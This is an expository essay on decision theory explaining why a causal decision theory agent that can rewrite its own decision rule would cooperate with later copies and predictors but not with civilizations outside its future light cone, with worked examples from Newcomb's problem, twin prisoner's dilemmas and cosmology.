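# Why causal decision theory agents would not self-modify to trade acausally with agents outside their light cone

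## Causal decision theory, acausal trade and light cones

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. A CDT agent will sometimes have reason to stop following CDT. If it expects to meet copies of itself tomorrow, or someone who can predict its choices, changing its decision rule today may have the best effects.

Suppose a CDT agent that can rewrite its own decision rule learns that the universe is very large and probably contains civilizations it can never contact. Some of their members probably reason much as it does. They want things that it could easily provide where it lives, and they could do the same for it where they live. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, argued that agents who care about such distant places have good reason to cooperate in this way, but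 also pointed out that a CDT agent would not come to do so by rewriting itself. The agent has reason to make commitments only about copies and predictions that derive from its future self, and the distant civilizations are neither.

### Two readings of expected utility

CDT and its older rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), share most of their machinery. Under both, an agent goes through its possible acts one at a time. For each act it multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by the probability of that outcome if it does the act, and adds up the products. It then takes the act with the highest total. The disagreement is over the words "if it does the act", and Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, treat the rival theories as different ways of filling in that one blank. With *a* for the act, *o* for an outcome and U for utility, the two formulas are:

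EDT: EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*)

CDT: EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | do(*a*)) · U(*o*)

In evidential decision theory (EDT), P(*o* | *a*) is an ordinary conditional probability. The agent supposes it has learned that it does *a* and revises all its beliefs to fit, including beliefs about the past and about people it can't influence. An EDT agent therefore picks the act it would most like to learn that it does.

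The "do" in the second formula stands for an intervention. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe the procedure on a causal graph, a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects. The agent cuts the arrows leading into the node for its own act, sets that node to *a* and updates the probabilities of the act's effects. Anything that is not causally downstream of the act keeps its earlier probability.

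Most of the time this makes no difference, because an act is usually evidence only for the things it causes.

### Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma

The standard case of disagreement is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

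An EDT agent treats its choice as evidence about what the opaque box contains. If it takes only that box, the box is 99% likely to be full, so the choice is worth $990,000. Taking both boxes is worth only $11,000, a 1% chance of the million plus the sure thousand. A CDT agent assigns some probability *p* to the money already being in the box, and nothing it does now can change that probability. Taking one box is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more, so it takes both. The predictor has usually foreseen this and left the opaque box empty, so the CDT agent usually leaves with $1,000.

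Two-boxing has many defenders, even though this result seems to count against CDT. In a survey of professional philosophers that Oesterheld cites, about 30% favoured taking both boxes and about 20% favoured taking one. Part of the reason is that the simplest form of EDT does badly in other problems. In one example, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. An EDT agent who would enjoy smoking still abstains, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion, even though abstaining does not reduce its risk of cancer. The philosopher David Lewis called this kind of behaviour "an irrational policy of managing the news".

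The prisoner's dilemma between identical agents has the same structure as Newcomb's problem and comes closer to the matter of trade. Two deterministic agents run the same program, know it, and must each cooperate or defect without communicating. Soares and Fallenstein use these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
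| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A CDT agent assigns some fixed probability *p* to the other agent cooperating. Cooperating is then worth 2*p*, and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1. Defecting is always worth 1 more, whatever *p* is, so both agents defect and get 1 each. An EDT agent notices that the two choices must match, compares 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates.

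This also works with an imperfect copy. If the other agent makes the same choice with probability *q*, an EDT agent values cooperation at 2*q* and defection at 3 − 2*q*, so it cooperates whenever *q* is above 75%. A CDT agent defects whatever the value of *q*, because *q* measures a correlation and the CDT agent's choice has no effect on the other agent.

Logical decision theories, which include timeless, updateless and functional decision theory, treat a choice as the output of an algorithm that may also be running in a copy of the agent or in a predictor's model of it. Yudkowsky and Soares set out the functional version, in which the agent asks which output of its decision function would have the best results, counting every place where that output makes a difference. They compare this with two calculators on different sides of the universe, built by species that never met. Both will give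 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. A functional agent takes one box and cooperates with its twin, as an EDT agent does. It smokes in the lesion case, because the lesion does not compute the agent's choice. But the agent must consider what would follow if a fixed function had a different output from the one it really has. That is a bit like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 had a different answer, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfying account of how to do it.

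### Superrationality and acausal trade

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described a many-player game of this kind in 1983. In Oesterheld's version, 20 people receive the same letter and must reply with C or D without talking to one another. Each C pays every other player $2, and each D pays its sender $5. The players care only about their own bank balances, and they learn from the letter that Hofstadter picked them because they think alike about odd problems like this.

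If all 20 send C, each gets 19 × $2 = $38. If all send D, each gets $5. A lone defector gets $43, and a lone cooperator gets nothing. A player's own C pays that player nothing, so a CDT agent sends D, and 20 CDT agents get $5 each.

Suppose a player takes the similarity seriously, and expects *k* more of the other 19 players to cooperate if she sends C than if she sends D. By EDT's formula, C is then worth 2*k* − 5 dollars more than D, so it is the better choice when *k* exceeds 2.5. This requires only that her own cooperation raise her estimate of each other player's chance of cooperating by about 13 percentage points. The required correlation is even weaker with more players, which is why people who reason this way are so interested in a universe with a vast number of similar reasoners.

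Hofstadter called this kind of cooperation superrationality. His argument relied on the players' common rationality. If the game has one rational answer, just as 507 divided by 13 has one correct answer, then every rational player will find it. Oesterheld prefers to base the argument on the players' similar ways of thinking, which doesn't require an authority to certify that everyone is rational.

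The argument fails easily when a player has other good evidence about what the others will do. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a player is about to post her C when a postal worker with an excellent record of predicting replies tells her that 18 of the other 19 players are going to defect. Her own choice then gives her almost no further evidence about theirs, so the argument for C fails. People on Earth usually know a good deal about one another, so Oesterheld expects superrationality to matter little here. But we know almost nothing about the inhabitants of distant galaxies, so our own reasoning may be some of the best evidence we have about them.

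Acausal trade is mutually beneficial cooperation between agents who cannot causally affect each other, in which each acts on its reasoning about what the other does. Suppose one agent cares mostly about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. Another cares mostly about art and lives where there is plenty of both art and suffering. The first could foster some art with little loss to its own aims, and the second could relieve some suffering. If they reason alike, each can take its own generosity as evidence of the other's, even though they cannot communicate or check on each other. Oesterheld called the large-scale version multiverse-wide superrationality, but it is now usually called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). He used "multiverse" loosely, to include a single universe big enough to hold many agents.

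Players in Hofstadter's donation game receive dollars, but a civilization that cannot affect us cannot send us anything. Its members' actions benefit the suffering-reducer only if the suffering-reducer cares what happens where they live. A pure egoist gains nothing from their generosity, and neither does someone who cares only about their own planet.

The same holds in the other direction. Oesterheld imagines the Namuhs, a species keenly interested in acausal cooperation who care only about Namuhs and whose bodies could not exist under our laws of physics. We could do nothing for them even if we wanted to. It is uncertain how many agents care about remote places. Most people would save a child drowning in a nearby pond but give fairly little to charities abroad, which suggests that concern tends to fade with distance.

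The puzzle arises only if the CDT agent in the opening case cares about what happens in those civilizations, because otherwise it has nothing to gain. An agent with such values would welcome their help, but it would still decline to help them, for the same reason it defects against its twin.

### Light cones and the reachable universe

Physics limits which agents an agent can influence. Because nothing travels faster than light, an event (a particular place at a particular time) can affect only the events that a signal at light speed or slower could reach from it. These events make up its future light cone. Its past light cone contains the events from which such a signal could have reached it. Two events that lie outside each other's light cones are called spacelike separated, and neither can affect the other.

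These relations hold between events, but it is easy to apply them to agents by mistake. Consider a civilization one billion light years away. What it does today is spacelike separated from what we do today. But a signal we send now will arrive in a little over a billion years, and anything the civilization does after that, if it still exists, will be in the future light cone of our sending the signal, so we can still affect it.

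Because the expansion of space is accelerating, light that leaves Earth today will never reach some galaxies, however long it travels. In a static space, it would eventually reach every civilization. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the limit at 16.5 billion light years, measured by how far away the galaxies are now, and calls the region inside it the affectable universe. This region holds roughly 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those in the observable universe, and loses about three more every year. In about 150 billion years, it will contain only our Local Group, the 55 or so galaxies that gravity holds together with the Milky Way.

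From Ord's figures one can read off what kind of contact is possible with a civilization that exists now:

| Distance today (billion light years) | What physics allows from now on |
|---|---|
| Up to 8.2 | We can send a signal and get an answer |
| 8.2 to 16.5 | We can affect it, but no reply to us can get back |
| 16.5 to 33 | Neither can reach the other's home, though travellers from both could meet in between |
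| Beyond 33 | Nothing it does can affect anything that we can affect |

Ordinary trade, with offers and replies, is thus possible only within the innermost region.

An agent can sometimes see places that it cannot affect. *The Expanding Universe* (Davis, 2025) gives the example of the Hubble Deep Field, a photograph in which most of the galaxies now lie past the horizon. We see them by light that left them billions of years ago. An agent could in principle find signs of an ancient civilization in such a galaxy and learn something about its habits, but it could not affect anything that happens there now. Cosmologists generally believe that galaxies continue in much the same pattern far beyond what we can see, perhaps without end, so if other civilizations exist, most of them are probably too far away for us to see.

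Ord's figures depend on the standard cosmological model, in which dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density. This assumption is less secure than it was when he wrote. Lahav and Shah (2026), in *ΛCDM in a courtroom*, report that the combined data now favour a changing dark energy at 3.2 to 3.4 sigma. They put this at odds of about five to one, well short of the usual standard for a discovery, and conclude that the case is "Not Proven". In the rival model they plot, matter dominates the universe again in about 6 billion years and the expansion slows.

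If the acceleration ends for good, the horizon disappears. *Relaxation Dark Energy* (2026) analyzes one such model, in which light leaving Earth today would eventually reach any galaxy. But a signal to a galaxy now 20 billion light years away would still take more than 20 billion years to arrive, long after whoever lives there today had made their choices. Other universes, if there are any, would remain unreachable.

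## How a causal agent decides whether to change its own decision rule

A CDT agent evaluates a change to its own decision rule by the formula it uses for any other act. The choices it makes afterwards are among the effects of the change. If *r* is a rule that the agent could adopt now, the value of adopting it is:

EU(adopt *r*) = Σ P(*o* | do(adopt *r*)) · U(*o*)

The agent works out the effects of each decision rule it could adopt, judges its current rule, CDT, by the same standard, and chooses the rule with the best effects. These effects include other agents' reactions to the new rule.

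Suppose the agent hears about Newcomb's problem a day before the predictor studies the agent. If it rewrites itself to take only the opaque box, the predictor will probably notice and put in the million, so the agent can expect $990,000. If it leaves itself alone, it will take both boxes, the predictor will probably foresee this, and the agent can expect $11,000. An EDT agent in front of the boxes would calculate the same figures, but here they come from causal effects, because the rewriting affects what the predictor finds and therefore whether she fills the box.

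In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) compares an irrevocable resolution of this kind to pressing a button that locks in the choice, and says that all decision theories endorse it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz also considers this uncontroversial. He describes committing yourself as turning your future self into an automaton that is sure to take one box.

A CDT agent doesn't make such a commitment every time an act is bad news, though. In Yudkowsky's variant of the smoking case, a gene causes both fatal throat abscesses and a taste for chewing gum, and chewing gum gives some protection against the abscesses. Resolving today never to chew gum wouldn't change the agent's genes and would deprive it of that protection, so a CDT agent doesn't make that resolution.

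Whether a CDT agent wants to be committed to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem also depends on when it makes the choice. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a draft article on an explanatory website, describes a CDT agent that pays $100, before the predictor arrives, for an assistant who will threaten to shoot it unless it leaves the $1,000 behind. The agent would pay $100,000 if it had to. If it unexpectedly gets the chance after the predictor has left, it pays another $100 to send the assistant away, even if it believes that the predictor foresaw all this and left the other box empty.

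A causal decision theorist can reply that the agent's preferences never changed, since it would always rather have $1,001,000 than $1,000,000. Committing early and choosing late are different acts, because only the early commitment influences the predictor. Yudkowsky sets out this reply but doesn't accept it, because people who take one box get the same money no matter when they decided to.

### Before and after the copying

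Soares and Fallenstein use a timeline to show how the agent's answer changes. An agent will play the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, with the payoffs given earlier. It has one chance to rewrite itself before it is copied, and each of the two agents has another chance afterwards.

| Time | Event | What a CDT agent does |
|---|---|---|
| *t* = 1 | The agent can rewrite itself | Rewrites itself to cooperate |
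| *t* = 2 | Someone copies the agent | |
| *t* = 3 | Each of the two can rewrite itself | Refuses, if it still follows CDT |
| *t* = 4 | The two play the prisoner's dilemma | Defects, if it still follows CDT |

At *t* = 1 there is only one agent, and both players will have whatever decision rule it has when it is copied. It will get 1 if it keeps CDT, because both will defect, and 2 if it turns itself into a cooperator, because both will cooperate. So it rewrites itself, and would sacrifice up to 1 unit of utility for the chance to do so.

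Suppose that it missed this chance and two CDT agents reach *t* = 3. They are already in the twin prisoner's dilemma, except that each is now choosing whether to become a cooperator. They know that they will decide alike, but neither agent's rewriting causes the other's. Each finds, as before, that cooperating would lower its payoff by 1 whatever the other does, so both refuse and get 1 each.

If an outside programmer could alter only one of the two agents at this point, she would do best to make it defect, because her change would leave the other agent as it was. Soares and Fallenstein say that CDT gets this case right. They object to CDT when the agents decide for themselves whether to change, because then one can't rewrite itself unless the other does too.

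The change at *t* = 1 also has to last. If the agent promised itself to cooperate but kept following CDT, both copies would break the promise, since each would expect to gain 1 by defecting against a cooperator. An agent that has replaced its rule no longer uses CDT to decide whether to change back.

### The donation game with copies

Oesterheld tells a similar story about Hofstadter's donation game. Omega, a perfectly reliable and trustworthy predictor, tells a player one morning that she will play the next day. Omega will make 19 atom-by-atom copies of her overnight to be the other players, and the payouts will be a thousand times the usual ones. Omega leaves her a book that teaches people to use self-hypnosis to commit to any action. She follows CDT and doesn't care how much money her copies have.

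If she ignores the book, all 20 players will send D the next day and she will get $5,000. If she uses it to commit herself to C, all 20 will send C and she will get $38,000. The book is therefore worth up to $33,000 to her.

Her gains all come from what the copies do, since choosing C herself only loses her the bonus for choosing D. In Oesterheld's causal diagram, arrows run from her commitment to her own decision and every copy's, and from all these decisions to her payout. No arrows connect one player's decision to another's. The commitment works because it is a cause of every copy's choice.

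If the CDT player's commitment caused only *k* copies to cooperate, she would gain 2*k* − 5 dollars by making it, so *k* would need to be above 2.5. A superrational player in Hofstadter's original game uses the same formula and threshold, but her *k* is the number of extra cooperators she expects on learning that she herself cooperates, not the number she causes to cooperate. If the CDT player doesn't open the book until the next morning, when the copies already exist, *k* is zero and committing loses her the $5.

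A player who already accepts superrationality doesn't need the book, because she will send C anyway. The same is true of a CDT agent who cares about her copies' wealth as much as her own, since sending C gives them $38 in total and costs her only $5.

The CDT player, however, has not come to value cooperation, and would commit herself to a less cooperative rule if she could. The $38 assumes that none of the players can tell whether she is the original. If they could tell, the player would gain more by adopting the rule "send C if you are a copy and D if you are the original". All 19 copies would then pay her and she would keep her own bonus, for a total of $43, or $43,000 at Omega's rates.

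### One rule in place of many commitments

An agent that expects to meet many predictors and copies could make a separate commitment for each occasion. Oesterheld points out that it could instead adopt a single, more general rule at time *t*. Under this rule, it acts in any later situation as it would have committed itself at *t* to act in that situation.

This can be put in terms of policies, where a policy π assigns an act to every situation the agent might find itself in. Let P_t stand for the agent's probabilities at *t*, calculated with its causal graph at *t*. The best policy is the one that maximizes:

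EU_t(π) = Σ P_t(*o* | do(π)) · U(*o*)

From then on, the agent does whatever this policy assigns to its situation. It doesn't have to work out the whole policy in advance, or even know which problems are coming. It can wait until a problem arises, as long as it then asks what would have been best from the standpoint of *t*.

Such a rule sometimes requires acts that look plainly bad when the time comes. In a variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million there. Both CDT and EDT agents take everything in sight, and so they usually find the second box empty. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, put their expected winnings at $11,000. An agent that had committed itself beforehand to leaving the $1,000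 whenever it saw the million could expect $990,010. (The last $10 comes from the 1% of cases in which it finds the second box empty and takes the thousand.)

MacDermott and colleagues call a decision theory updateless if it evaluates whole policies without first updating on what the agent has observed. An updateless agent acts as it would have committed itself to act, even if it never had the chance to commit. In their comparison, an updateless version of CDT takes one box in both forms of Newcomb's problem. It still defects against its twin, because its own policy does not cause the twin's. Choosing between policies is therefore not enough to make a CDT agent behave like one that follows functional decision theory.

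### Why the agent fixes its standpoint at *t*

The CDT agent in the copying timeline has the same preferences at *t* = 1 and *t* = 3, and maximizes expected utility both times. Soares and Fallenstein attribute the change in its behaviour to a change in its "optimization target", which covers both the agent's preferences and its way of working out what would happen if it acted differently. The target changes because what the agent does at *t* = 1 causally affects both players' choices, while what it does at *t* = 3 affects only its own.

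This drift threatens the agent at *t* = 1 in much the same way as a coming change in its values would. Its later self will aim at something else and so get 1 where it could have had 2. To prevent this, the agent commits its later self to doing, for the rest of its existence, whatever would have been best according to the causal counterfactuals of *t* = 1.

An agent that can choose any target at time *t* compares the candidates using its causal graph at *t*, the only standard it has. According to that graph, a copy that someone made of the agent yesterday will do the same thing whichever rule the agent adopts, so a more generous target that also cooperates with that copy loses 1 and gains nothing. A target that keeps drifting does badly too, because it gives up the gains from copies that nobody has made yet. The agent therefore ranks the target of time *t* highest.

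Soares and Fallenstein address the objection that programmers might not need to settle the right decision theory in advance if a capable AI system will improve its own decision procedure anyway. They argue that a system that starts with CDT would fix how it handles Newcomblike problems that begin after the change, but would continue to do badly in those that began earlier.

### Son-of-CDT

Decision theorists in this literature call the result Son-of-CDT, meaning the rule that a CDT agent would give itself or its successor if it could choose any rule at all. Arbital gives the usual summary for an agent that gains the power to rewrite itself at 7am: it will follow logical decision theory about correlations formed after 7am and CDT about correlations formed before. (The clock time here is a convenient stand-in for causal order.)

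Such an agent cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma with a selfish clone of itself made at 8am but defects against one made at 6am, even though the 6am clone will have modified itself to use the same decision rule by the time they play.

Arbital's *Son of CDT* says that all later agents will keep the same dividing moment as the first, which is when the original CDT agent wrote the code. Suppose that a CDT agent rewrites itself on Monday, someone copies it on Wednesday, and it builds a successor on Friday. Under the Monday rule, it cooperates with the Wednesday copy. A successor whose rule counted only correlations formed after Friday would defect against that copy, and the copy, reasoning in the same way, would build a successor that defected too. Judged from Monday, this mutual defection is a loss, so the agent gives its successor the Monday date.

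Son-of-CDT is more stable than CDT in this respect. A CDT agent that never rewrites itself evaluates its options anew from each moment it is in, and may regret not having committed itself earlier.

### Skyrms, Burgess and Meacham on binding oneself

Philosophers discussed the underlying idea well before it acquired this name. Brian Skyrms observed in 1982 that the question of which decision method to use for a series of problems "is itself a decision problem" (quoted in Meacham 2010, *Binding and Its Consequences*). He called such a series a world. A decision rule will recommend adopting a conflicting rule in some worlds and will be "self-recommending" in others. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether CDT recommends itself in general, since that depends on the problems the agent expects to face.

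Soares and Fallenstein credit Simon Burgess, who wrote about Newcomb's problem in 2004, with explaining why a CDT agent would pay for the chance to commit itself. Burgess divided the problem into two stages, before and after the predictor gets the information she will use. In the first stage, the agent can still influence what goes into the opaque box, so it should commit itself to taking only that box. In the second stage, it no longer can, so taking both boxes is the rational choice. The copying timeline can be divided in the same way, into the stages before and after the copying.

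Meacham defined self-recommending rules more exactly, using comprehensive strategies, which are functions that assign an available act to every decision problem an agent could face. A rule is self-recommending if the strategies that describe how its followers would act are among those that rank highest under the rule. Any rule can fail this test for uninteresting reasons. For example, someone who knows that a coin landed heads, but expects to have forgotten it by the time she can bet, would rather her later self bet on heads than follow any theory. Meacham therefore considers only agents who expect to keep their values, learn from evidence in the normal way and stick to their rule.

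CDT still fails, and it can fail without copies or predictors. Meacham's example is a puzzle that Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne published in 2004. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve faster and faster, finishing in two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the first is worth ½, the second ¼, and so on. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God expels her from Eden, which is worth −10 to her.

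Eve reasons that one piece can't change whether she takes finitely or infinitely many, so she is better off taking each piece whatever she does about the rest. She takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, when refusing them all would have left her with 0. If she could bind herself at the start to take the first hundred pieces and then stop, she would get almost the whole apple and stay in Eden. The commitment would benefit her only by changing her own later choices.

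Binding helps an agent when it is an additional option that takes the agent straight to the outcome a plan would have produced. Self-modification is such an option, since the agent that would have abandoned the plan no longer exists when the time comes to carry it out. Meacham points out that willpower, the ability to make a plan and go through with it, would not help an agent that still follows standard decision theory, because such an agent has to abandon either the plan or the theory whenever they conflict.

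Meacham also describes a "cohesive" decision theory, which tells agents to do what they would have bound themselves to do if they had been able. It rates each comprehensive strategy, causally or evidentially, by the agent's initial probabilities and utilities. It closely resembles Son-of-CDT, the rule that a CDT agent adopts at *t*, but Son-of-CDT goes back to the moment when the agent actually rewrote itself. A cohesive agent needs no such moment, so it can refuse the apple's later pieces without having prepared for Satan's visit.

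Meacham proposed the theory while arguing against a defence of standard decision theory. On that defence, Eve's misfortune is due to her inability to bind herself. Meacham replies that other decision rules would have kept her out of trouble without binding. Whether this need for binding refutes CDT is a separate question from whether a CDT agent would bind itself if it could, and hardly anyone disputes that it would.

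### When a different successor would be better

The formula for adopting a rule counts every effect of the adoption, including effects that don't go through the agent's choices. The usual summary of Son-of-CDT assumes that the rest of the world responds only to what the successor does, not to how it chooses, but this need not be true.

Arbital uses two imaginary beings to show what an unfair test of a decision theory would look like. Upsilon fills the opaque box only for agents that take one box because that option comes first alphabetically. Omicron hits CDT agents on the head with a sledgehammer whatever they choose. Newcomb's predictor, in contrast, only cares which boxes people take.

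But a CDT agent that is choosing a successor has no reason to care whether its environment is fair. It would build a successor that chooses options alphabetically if it expected Upsilon to examine that successor often enough for the rewards to outweigh the losses from choosing that way elsewhere. If Omicron were the main danger, almost any rule other than CDT would do. Yudkowsky appropriately claims only that a causal agent that can modify itself will choose to imitate an agent using his timeless decision theory "on a large class of problems".

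Because its choice depends on rewards, a CDT agent could also have an ordinary causal reason to adopt a rule of cooperating with distant civilizations. It would do so if someone nearby offered it a large enough payment and could check that it had adopted the rule.

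## Why the new rule leaves out agents the change cannot affect

If nobody nearby pays the agent to adopt it, a rule of cooperating with a distant civilization can only earn back its cost through what that civilization does. Let *b* be the value to the agent of the counterpart's cooperation, and *c* the net cost to the agent of cooperating itself. "Modify" means adopting a rule of cooperating with this counterpart, and "keep" means carrying on with CDT and defecting. The formula for adopting a rule then gives:

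EU(modify) = P(counterpart cooperates | do(modify)) × *b* − *c*

EU(keep) = P(counterpart cooperates | do(keep)) × *b*

So the agent modifies itself only if:

[P(counterpart cooperates | do(modify)) − P(counterpart cooperates | do(keep))] × *b* > *c*

The bracket is the amount by which the change itself raises the chance that the counterpart cooperates. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, *b* is 2 and *c* is 1. Before the copying, modifying raises that chance from 0 to 1. Since 2 is more than 1, the agent modifies itself. After the copying, the bracket is zero, so the agent refuses. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor cooperates by putting in the million. A day ahead, rewriting raises the chance that it does so from 1% to 99%, which is worth $980,000 to the agent and costs it $1,000.

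For a counterpart outside the future light cone of the change, the bracket is zero, so the agent won't modify itself if doing so would lose it any utility. When a CDT agent is certain that its acts have no effect on something, supposing one of those acts doesn't change that thing's probability. Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, calls this the Constraint on Imaging, where "imaging" is the technical name for supposing an act causally. Both probabilities in the bracket therefore equal the agent's ordinary probability that the distant civilization cooperates, and they cancel.

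The size of that probability doesn't matter. An agent that was 99% sure of a distant civilization's generosity would use 99% for both probabilities in the bracket, so their difference would still be zero. Making *b* larger doesn't help either, because *b* is multiplied by that zero. An EDT agent uses the same inequality without the two "do"s, and if the civilization reasons much as the agent does, the bracket could be close to 1.

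This constraint applies only if the agent is certain that its change cannot affect the civilization. Suppose the agent gives a small probability ε to some unknown physical channel through which its change would make the civilization cooperate. The bracketed term is then ε, and the agent should modify itself if ε × *b* exceeds *c*. Even a tiny ε could be enough if *b* is large, although the agent would have to subtract the probability that the same channel would stop the civilization from cooperating. This would be an ordinary causal gamble on unfamiliar physics, and it would not depend on any similarity between the two agents' reasoning.

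### The donation game with distant players

As an illustrative calculation, take the payoffs of Oesterheld's donation game and put the other 19 players outside the future light cone of the player's change. The dollars now stand for whatever she values in what they do where they live. If *k* of them cooperate, she gets the following:

| Distant players who cooperate (*k*) | She keeps CDT and sends D | She modifies herself and sends C |
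|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5 | $0 |
| 10 | $25 | $20 |
| 19 | $43 | $38 |

She doesn't know *k*, so she uses its expected value, E[*k*]. Keeping CDT is worth 5 + 2E[*k*] dollars, and modifying is worth 2E[*k*] dollars. Her change can't affect *k*, so E[*k*] is the same in both cases, and modifying loses her $5 whatever the value of E[*k*].

A CDT agent can be sure that all 19 other players will do as she does, so that *k* will be 19 if she modifies herself and 0 if she doesn't, and still refuse to modify. The similarity affects her calculation only through her beliefs about what she is going to do. Suppose she starts out thinking it 50% likely that she will modify herself. E[*k*] is then 9.5, so keeping CDT is worth $24 and modifying is worth $19. This makes her more inclined to keep CDT, which lowers her estimate of *k*. By the time she gives modifying only a 10% chance, the two options are worth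 $8.80 and $3.80. Once she is certain she will keep CDT, they are worth $5 and $0. Her prospects get worse as she deliberates, but keeping CDT is always worth $5 more than modifying.

Philosophers use the term "decision dependence" for this effect of an agent's leanings on its expected utilities. It sometimes changes what CDT recommends. In a well-known case that Fusco discusses, Death writes in his appointment book weeks ahead whether he will be in Damascus or Aleppo, and the city he writes down is almost always the one his victim goes to. The more a traveller leans towards Aleppo, the more confident she becomes that Death will be there, and the better Damascus looks. CDT's recommendation cannot change in this way in Newcomb's problem, because taking both boxes is better by $1,000 at every stage of deliberation. It cannot change in the distant donation game either.

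### One rule for copies and strangers

The result changes if some of the other players are copies. Suppose Omega makes *m* of the 19 by copying the player after her change, and the other 19 − *m* are distant as before. She gets whatever the distant players send her whether or not she changes, so only the copies matter. As in the game with copies alone, the change is worth 2*m* − 5 dollars, so she loses $1 with two copies and gains $1 with three.

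With three copies, then, she modifies herself to cooperate, and this gives the 16 distant players $2 each. They get the money because, under the rules of the game, a single letter goes to everybody. She would have been just as willing to send C if it had paid them nothing.

We can see this by letting her answer each player separately. Divide the $5 bonus equally, so that each C costs its sender about 26 cents and pays only the player it is addressed to. With three copies, the possible rules compare as follows:

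| Rule | Gain from the copies | Bonus given up | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send C to everyone | $6 | $5.00 | $1.00 |
| Send C only to later copies | $6 | $0.79 | $5.21 |
| Send D to everyone | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Each distant player she includes costs her another 26 cents and earns her nothing, so the best rule leaves out all 16. Unlike the cruder rule, this one is worth adopting even to gain the cooperation of a single copy. She can write it without listing the distant players, by telling her later self to cooperate only with players whose choices depend on the change she is making now.

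An agent that couldn't tell the two groups apart might include some strangers by mistake. If an unidentified player is a later copy with probability *s*, sending C costs 26 cents and brings in 2*s* dollars on average, so it is worth sending when *s* is above about 13%. Distant civilizations are unlikely to benefit from this confusion, because an agent that considers fostering art for the sake of art lovers in another galaxy knows that they are not copies of it.

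Oesterheld writes that CDT's precommitment "does not imply cooperation with agents in other parts of the multiverse", though he makes a partial exception for quantum branches. His proposal for cooperation across the multiverse therefore needs agents who already accept some non-causal decision theory.

### Causal dependence, not time

Oesterheld speaks of problems that start in the future, and Arbital's summary of Son-of-CDT uses a clock time. *Decision Theories*, a primer on the discussion website Less Wrong, describes a similar cutoff. It explains that a CDT agent that can rewrite itself will turn into something more advanced than CDT, with the odd limitation that it will care only about decisions that others make after the rewriting.

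A reader corrected this in the comments, suggesting that the test should be whether the other agents' decisions causally depend on the physical event of the agent's deciding to modify itself. Many later decisions don't, such as those that are spacelike separated from the modification. The primer's author agreed, and explained that the original wording was slightly inaccurate to make it easier for beginners. Both treated the point as informally convincing but not yet properly understood. The inequality supports it, because the only thing in the bracket that can differ between agents is the effect of the change on them.

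The two criteria differ greatly for distant civilizations. Suppose an agent rewrites itself today, and a civilization a billion light years away makes an important choice next year. By the calendar, the choice comes after the rewriting, so an agent following a rule based on time would cooperate. But no influence from the rewriting could reach the civilization for more than a billion years, so the agent would make a sacrifice without affecting the civilization's choice. Relativity makes time an even less suitable criterion, because two observers in relative motion can disagree about which of two spacelike separated events came first, and neither is wrong.

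The new rule covers only choices that the change actually affects, and a choice can lie inside the change's future light cone without being affected by it. For example, a signal sent at 7am could easily reach the agent's 6am clone, which is in the next room at 9am. But no signal passes between them in their game, and the clone would make the same choice even if the agent had not modified itself.

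According to Arbital's article on Son-of-CDT, an agent with updateless decision theory chooses as if it controlled everything logically correlated with its choice, and can therefore bargain with agents across the multiverse. Son-of-CDT acts as if it controlled only the correlated things that are also causally downstream of its own creation.

| Counterpart | Does its choice depend on the change? | What the new rule does |
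|---|---|---|
| Copy made after the change | Yes, it inherits the new rule | Cooperates |
| Predictor who scans the agent after the change | Yes, she finds the new rule | Takes one box |
| Holder of a snapshot from before the change | No, even if the snapshot allows a perfect prediction | Takes both boxes |
| Distant civilization, before a signal could arrive | No | Defects |
| The same civilization, after a signal arrives | Only if it learns of the rule and responds to it | Cooperates if the inequality holds |
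| Civilization that no signal will ever reach | No | Defects |

The rule separates predictors who scanned the agent before it rewrote itself from those who scanned it afterward, just as it separates the 6am clone from the 8am clone. Arbital points out that Omega expects the same agent at 9am whether it uses a 6am or an 8am scan, yet an agent that rewrites itself at 7am arranges to take two boxes in the first case and one in the second. The commenter on the primer added that someone with an old snapshot could also watch how the new agent behaves. The new agent would treat this person differently depending on whether they acted on the prediction from the snapshot or an identical one from watching.

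The agent's change can matter causally to a civilization that a signal will reach later, as a reputation does. It might matter even if the civilization is too far away to reply, because an agent that cares what happens there can benefit without a reply. But the change cannot affect choices the civilization makes before the news arrives, which at such distances takes many billions of years.

### Agents with a common ancestor

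A change that someone made earlier can affect two agents that can never affect each other. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) describes a mystical brand that forces all its bearers to cooperate with one another. From a causal point of view, an agent clearly should not accept the brand if it will never interact with the other bearers, because its own brand has no effect on theirs. But if all these agents had a common ancestor, the ancestor would want each of them to accept every such brand available.

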